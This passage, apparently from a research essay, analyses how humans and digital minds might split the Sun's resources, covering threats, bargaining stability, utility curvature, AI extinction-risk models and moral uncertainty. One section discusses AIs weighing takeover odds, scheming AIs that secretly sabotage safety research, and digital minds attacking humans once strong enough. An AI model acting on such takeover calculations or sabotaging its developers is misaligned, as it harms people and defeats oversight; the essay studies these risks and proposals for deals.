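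Threats that people do carry out could do much more harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as a normal unit does good, the harm would outweigh all the good done by the other 99%.

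Threats are a serious problem for anyone who expects trade to produce a good future, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how likely they are. Forethought says it has not looked into threats in depth, and that people publish little about them because learning about them can make them more likely. It also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

The tools that make agreements trustworthy can also make threats more credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitments as "dual-use". An AI that can bind itself to delete private information after a negotiation can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

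### Whether the agreement would last

Suppose humans and digital minds agree that humans get 0.01% of the Sun, and the digital minds later become strong enough to attack. If their utility is linear in resources and they would lose everything in a failed attack, they should attack only if their chance of winning is above 99.99%. The threshold is 96% under Nash's division and 92% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A tiny human share is therefore safer than a large one in this respect, because the digital minds have less to gain by taking it. But this protection disappears if they are certain to win, or if they would lose almost nothing in a failed attack.

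Shulman and Bostrom see both a practical and a moral problem in keeping their compromise. The practical problem is maintaining rules that protect humans and animals when highly capable machines outnumber and outpace them. If those machines had equal votes, they would control transfer payments and the system of property rights. The supportive majority of digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom propose would also have to design its successors to be supportive.

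Even if people favour the agreement beforehand, they might have no moral right to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same measures for beings that weren't digital. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, they would probably accept limits on reproduction, such as requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs. If people could copy themselves at will, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds could therefore be fair. Designing minds to support human privileges is harder to justify by this test. Parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to editing embryos so that the children were certain to respect them.

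#### Agreeing before one side is ahead

Forethought's essay on early agreements examines a similar problem between the United States and China. Each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to one. If both have logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an equal split of 5,000 each. If one country's chance of winning rose above about 92%, it would prefer the gamble.

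Humans have the same reason to settle early. But unlike the two countries in the example, a digital side whose utility is linear in resources would accept only a share at least as large as its chance of taking everything.

Forethought considers several ways of holding such a deal together:

- The parties grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, and no single violation can be decisive.
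- They agree for a fixed period and renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, but an approaching deadline can start a race for the stronger position.
- Each hands some authority to AI systems that will enforce the terms even against the party that built them.
- They jointly build an outside enforcer, or merge important functions so that neither can easily do without the other.

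Forethought is more hopeful than not, although it doubts that leaders would trust such untested systems. The first two methods depend on a rough balance of power, so they would fail if digital minds became thousands of times as strong as humans. An enforcer might still work after that change, but only if it grew as fast as the parties it restrained and nobody could corrupt it. In his article, Drexler is more confident that unequal parties can be secure against one another, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

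#### Deals with AI systems

Other proposals concern AI systems that might soon exist and might not share their makers' aims. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an AI that values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would give up the attempt only in return for more than half the universe. The essay therefore recommends training AIs so that extra resources quickly lose value for them. In its main example, an AI's utility saturates so fast that it would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. Even if the AI's utility levelled off 10,000 times more slowly, the figure would be only about $3.9 million.

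This reverses the bargain over the Sun. Here the AI's welfare levels off as its resources grow, so humans can offer it a small share and keep almost everything. But the offer works only if the AI thinks humans are more likely to hand over its share than a rebellion is to succeed. The essay acknowledges that no such offer would work on an AI nearly certain to win.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of seizing power themselves. Such an AI might agree to reveal its real aims, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI kept its word. Even an AI with linear preferences might accept, because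 otherwise it would probably be replaced by a newer model with different aims. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version thinks the case for deals is extremely strong for AIs whose preferences flatten out at the scale of the universe, since satisfying them would take a tiny fraction of future resources.

Redwood Research considers credible promises the main obstacle. An AI can't sue anyone, its developers control nearly everything it sees, and it may forget a negotiation that they remember. Several authors have tried to address this:

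- Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, discusses deals in which AIs agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate them later. Payment depends on showing that the AIs complied and that they would spend the resources acceptably.
- Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a special phrase that a company would use only in messages it had verified as honest, and compensation for AIs that suffer harm as a result of helping.
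- *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that less depends on long-term promises.

Short deals seem the most workable of these, but dividing the Sun would take longer than a few months. All these proposals are also meant to reassure a weak AI that much stronger humans will keep their side of the deal, whereas humans would be the weaker party in a world of super-beneficiaries. A record of keeping promises to AIs might encourage digital minds to keep theirs, but digital minds with linear utility would still gain by taking the human share if they could do so safely.

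## Choosing under risk and under doubt about the right curve

People may have to choose between a guaranteed share of the endowment and a gamble for all of it. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that someone values exactly as much as the gamble. Suppose that a fair coin toss gives humans the Sun's whole output on heads and leaves them with today's resources on tails. Under logarithmic utility, heads is worth 44.2 doublings and tails is worth none, so the toss is worth

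½ × 44.2 + ½ × 0 = 22.1 doublings.

That is about 4.5 million times today's resources. The whole Sun is 2 × 10^13 times today's resources, so humans should give up the toss for a guaranteed share of about one part in 4.5 million. The same number appears twice because it is the square root of *R*. A party with linear welfare would give up the toss only for a guaranteed half.

If the chance of winning is *p*, the certainty equivalent is a share of *R*^−(1−*p*). For a 70% chance of the Sun, this is 0.01%. If 0.01% provides 70% of the possible gain, humans should prefer a guaranteed 0.01% when the chance of winning the whole Sun is below 70%, and prefer the gamble when it is higher. As with Bernoulli's coin toss, this assumes that people are neutral towards risk in welfare itself.

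Because the two certainty equivalents differ, the two sides can gain from a trade. Suppose the toss decides whether humans or digital minds control the Sun. If they agree on a 0.01% human share instead, humans go from an expected 22 doublings to a guaranteed 31, and digital minds go from an expected half of the Sun to a guaranteed 99.99%.

Digital minds can also take over a risk that nobody can remove. Suppose humans own a distant star like the Sun, and there is an even chance that nobody can ever reach it. Digital minds who already own the Sun could buy the star for 0.01% of the Sun's output. In expectation, humans would be almost nine doublings better off than if they had kept their claim, and digital minds would gain a claim worth half the Sun's output to them.

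### When losing means extinction

Suppose that tails means death, which has a utility of zero, and that a year of an average life is worth six years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, life today is then 8.7 doublings above death, and a life with an equal portion of the Sun is 52.9 above it. The toss is worth half of 52.9, or 26.4 doublings above death and 17.8 above life today. The table gives the certainty equivalents for several curves, as multiples of today's resources.

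| η | The Sun or life today | The Sun or death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 0.9 | 31 billion | 24 billion |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 4.5 million | 220,000 |
| 1.26 | 14 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 |

Someone with logarithmic welfare should accept the toss against death, but someone with η = 1.26 should give up 61% of their resources to avoid it. Most people would surely refuse the toss, which is some evidence against using the logarithm over this range.

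### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones uses the same reasoning in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption is *c* = *c*0 *e*^(*gT*) and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume *c* forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

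*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*).

Another year of use costs *δ* × *u*(*c*) in expected welfare and adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. People should therefore stop when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, people should stop when the value reaches 10.

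Under the logarithm, the left side equals 6 + ln(*c*/*c*0), so it reaches 10 when ln(*c*/*c*0) is 4. That takes 40 years and produces the 55-fold gain mentioned earlier, but the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three. If η is 2, the left side is 7*c*/*c*0 − 1. It reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If η is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

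The logarithmic result is also sensitive to *δ*. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both values of *δ* to illustrate the trade-off.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and mortality may also halve. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

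| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption adds little, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling. Longer lives add much more, because the ceiling limits only the welfare of each year. Caring more about future generations makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but much bolder if it also lengthens lives. At η = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality does not fall, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. A person who rejects logarithmic utility because it leads to reckless gambles could therefore face the same gambles again if resources buy years of life.

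Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, run a similar calculation with different assumptions. Suppose that growth would be 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 30% with one, that people discount future welfare at 3% a year, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% if η is 1.5 and about 0.001% if η is 2. If η is 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, because the expected welfare from successful AI is infinite.

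At η = 2, this limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, mainly because the two models place the zero point differently. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, so they already have 99.998% of the highest possible welfare. In Jones's model the multiple is seven, so they have 86%. Moving the zero point hardly mattered with logarithmic utility and a vast endowment, but with a saturating curve it can determine whether a gamble is sensible.

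Both models treat a risk of human extinction as no worse than the same probability of death for each person separately. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner add that the curvature describing how individuals spread their spending over time may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that they will develop it anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's output per person. In the main case, η is 2, the risk is 1% over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million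 simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

### Why a curve without a ceiling favours gambles

If welfare has no ceiling, a large enough prize can justify any chance of death short of certainty. With logarithmic utility, the prize has to grow extremely fast as the risk rises. A person whose life is 8.7 doublings above death should accept a 99% chance of dying only if the remaining 1% offers about 860 doublings. The 10^22 Sun-like stars offer 117 doublings, which justifies a risk of up to 93%. If η is 2 and the ceiling is seven-sixths of the value of life today, no prize justifies a risk above 14%.

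The classic test of unlimited prizes is the St Petersburg game, the coin-tossing game that Cramer was trying to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard version. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds a dollar to the average payout:

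½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The average payout is infinite, so someone whose welfare rises linearly with money should pay any finite price to play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4.

Bernoulli's logarithm solves this version. If we ignore the player's other wealth and measure welfare as the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the prizes give welfare of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected welfare is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2, which is the welfare of a guaranteed $4.

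In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prizes are 10^2, 10^4, 10^8 and 10^16 dollars, with the exponent doubling at each toss. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each prize again adds one unit to expected welfare, which is therefore infinite. The same problem arises for any curve without a ceiling, because one can always choose prizes worth 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on units of welfare.

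Menger concluded that only bounded utility is acceptable. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) calls this conclusion incorrect, and *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) gives a reason. Someone with logarithmic welfare would still refuse to pay their entire wealth for a ticket. In Menger's game, the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player who pays slightly less than their entire wealth is certain to come out ahead, and buying the ticket may be sensible.

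This is a fair reply to Menger's example but not to the general problem. Suppose the game pays nothing unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, a chance of about one in a million, and the later prizes stay the same. The expected gain in logarithmic welfare is still infinite, so the player should give up any amount short of their entire wealth for a ticket that almost certainly pays nothing.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) makes the more useful point that welfare doesn't need a limit if wealth has one. Suppose that the prizes multiply today's resources by 10^2, 10^4, 10^8 and so on, but can't exceed the 10^35.3 available from 10^22 Sun-like stars. The limit applies from the sixth prize onward. The game is worth a finite 6.1 units, equivalent to about 1.3 million times today's resources.

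However, this reply requires certainty that nobody could deliver more. If there is any chance that the promised prizes are possible, the expected welfare is infinite again. The prizes could also be experiences or years of life instead of resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of days in heaven, which need not lose value as they add up.

### The case for a ceiling and its costs

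A ceiling on welfare blocks all these games, since no series of prizes can keep doubling in value. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility for this reason. Bounded utility also follows from applying continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory, to games like these. According to this axiom, if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a game with infinite expected welfare, no such gamble exists, because even the slightest chance of playing C is better than B. But someone who believes welfare has no limit could reject continuity instead, so the axiom gives them little independent reason to change their mind.

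The main drawback of a ceiling on utility is that it makes people who are already close to it extremely cautious. Suppose that each person has an equal share of 0.01% of the Sun and can risk death for a chance to multiply that share by 10,000. Under logarithmic utility, they should accept up to a 25% chance of death. If η is 2, they should refuse any chance above one in 14 billion. Many people who live extremely well might find the second limit closer to their own attitude, but it implies that they should be reluctant to take even the risk of crossing a road to gain most of a solar system.

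Putting a floor under the value of bad outcomes creates the opposite problem. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers a world with so much suffering that its value is already near the floor, so further suffering would barely count. If we put separate limits on the good and the bad, it could be right to add any amount of suffering in exchange for a little happiness. Removing the floor brings back the earlier problem of small chances of terrible futures.

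Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding any chance below one in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than that, yet some order must occur. Ignoring small chances wouldn't affect Jones's result, since the one-in-three risk of extinction and the two-in-three chance of great wealth are both large.

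### Averaging over curves

Each calculation so far has assumed that people know which welfare curve is right. Suppose someone instead gives equal probability to the linear curve, the logarithmic curve and the curve with η = 1.26. Under these curves, 0.01% of the Sun provides 0.01%, 70% and 99.7% of the possible gain, an average of 57%.

That average treats the whole Sun as equally valuable under every curve. We could instead use the gain from doubling today's resources as the unit, since people know that part of the curve from experience. The whole Sun is then worth 20 trillion units if welfare is linear, 44 under the logarithm and 6 if η is 1.26. The average gain from the share is only 0.01% of the average gain from the whole, because the gains under the linear curve are far larger than those under the other two. If we drop η = 1.26 and split the probability between the linear curve and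 the logarithm, the figure exceeds 50% only if the linear curve has less than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

The second unit seems better for a factual question about one's own welfare. Surveys make a straight line very unlikely at ordinary incomes. But a curve that straightens out only far above those incomes would fit the surveys as well as a logarithmic one, and it could dominate the average across curves just as a straight line would. Expected welfare therefore depends mostly on the curve that rises fastest at the top, even if that curve is improbable.

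#### Averaging over moral views

Doubt about what is morally valuable leads to the same problem. Forethought imagines someone who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views and considers four futures, one of which is the common-sense utopia in our solar system.

| View of value | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
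| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average for the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A guaranteed utopia is then slightly worse than a gamble with a 54% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

This result depends on setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, which Forethought calls an entirely arbitrary choice. This scale also makes each view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

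An alternative is to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above are both linear in suffering, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. That requires multiplying every number in the unbounded view's row by 10,000. The two bounded views are the same for good futures, so their numbers don't change. The best feasible future then averages (10,000 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3,334, and the common-sense utopia averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87. The utopia is worth 0.026% as much as the best future, so a gamble with a 0.03% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise would be better than a guaranteed utopia.

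Forethought applies these methods to a choice between two policies. The safer policy gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder one gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The next table gives each policy's average value as a multiple of the best future's value.

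| How the views share a scale | Safer policy | Bolder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Under the first method, the bolder policy is far worse than extinction. Under the second, it is ten times as good as the safer one. Under equal variance, the two policies are similar in value, with the safer one slightly ahead. The person's confidence in each view is the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the choice of scale.

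### Hedging with a small human share

Shulman and Bostrom recommend their split partly as a hedge against moral error. Someone might be unsure whether to judge the future by the total view, with digital welfare rising linearly with resources, or by the welfare of 8.2 billion humans with logarithmic utility. If humans never multiply, giving them all the resources achieves almost nothing on the total view.

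| Policy for the Sun | Total view | Human view | Average, with equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | about 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Digital minds get everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Humans get 0.01% | 99.99% | 75% | 87% |

The split beats giving everything to digital minds for anyone who thinks the human view has more than about a one-in-7,500 chance of being right. It beats giving everything to humans for anyone who is at least 20% confident in the total view. On this scale, the argument for some human share is very strong and doesn't depend on the 90% figure.

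However, 0.01% is a rather small hedge. If *p* is one's confidence in the total view, the share with the highest average value is

*f* = (1 − *p*) / (36.6 *p*),

where 36.6 is the distance from death to an equal portion of the Sun in natural-log units. With equal confidence in both views, the best human share is 2.7%. A share of 0.01% is ideal only for someone who is 99.6% sure of the total view.

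Defenders of the total view can reply that the table leaves out how much is at stake. The human share could power 2 × 10^21 digital minds. If each has a life as good as an average human life today, and we measure both views in human doublings, the loss of those minds on the total view is about 50 billion times as large as the value of the share on the human view. Reserving the share for humans would then be worthwhile only if the total view had less than a one-in-50-billion chance of being right. Forethought reaches a similar but less extreme conclusion. On the methods it finds most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view, so that view should usually have more influence over choices between good futures.

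This reply proves too much if we apply it consistently. Even more could be at stake under a stranger moral theory, and we would then have to follow that theory over the total view, however improbable it was. This is the St Petersburg problem with moral theories in place of prizes. Forethought also mentions an objection to giving the unbounded view more influence. If supporters of that view had to choose where to have influence before knowing what the world was like, they would choose worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, so they might have very little influence here.

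A person could avoid choosing a scale by imagining a bargain between two advocates with equal power, one for each view. If they fail to agree, humans die and digital minds get nothing. Nash's rule then gives humans 2.9% of the Sun, close to the 2.7% from averaging the two views with equal confidence in each. But someone who accepts the total view has little reason to agree to a procedure that ignores how many lives they think are at stake.
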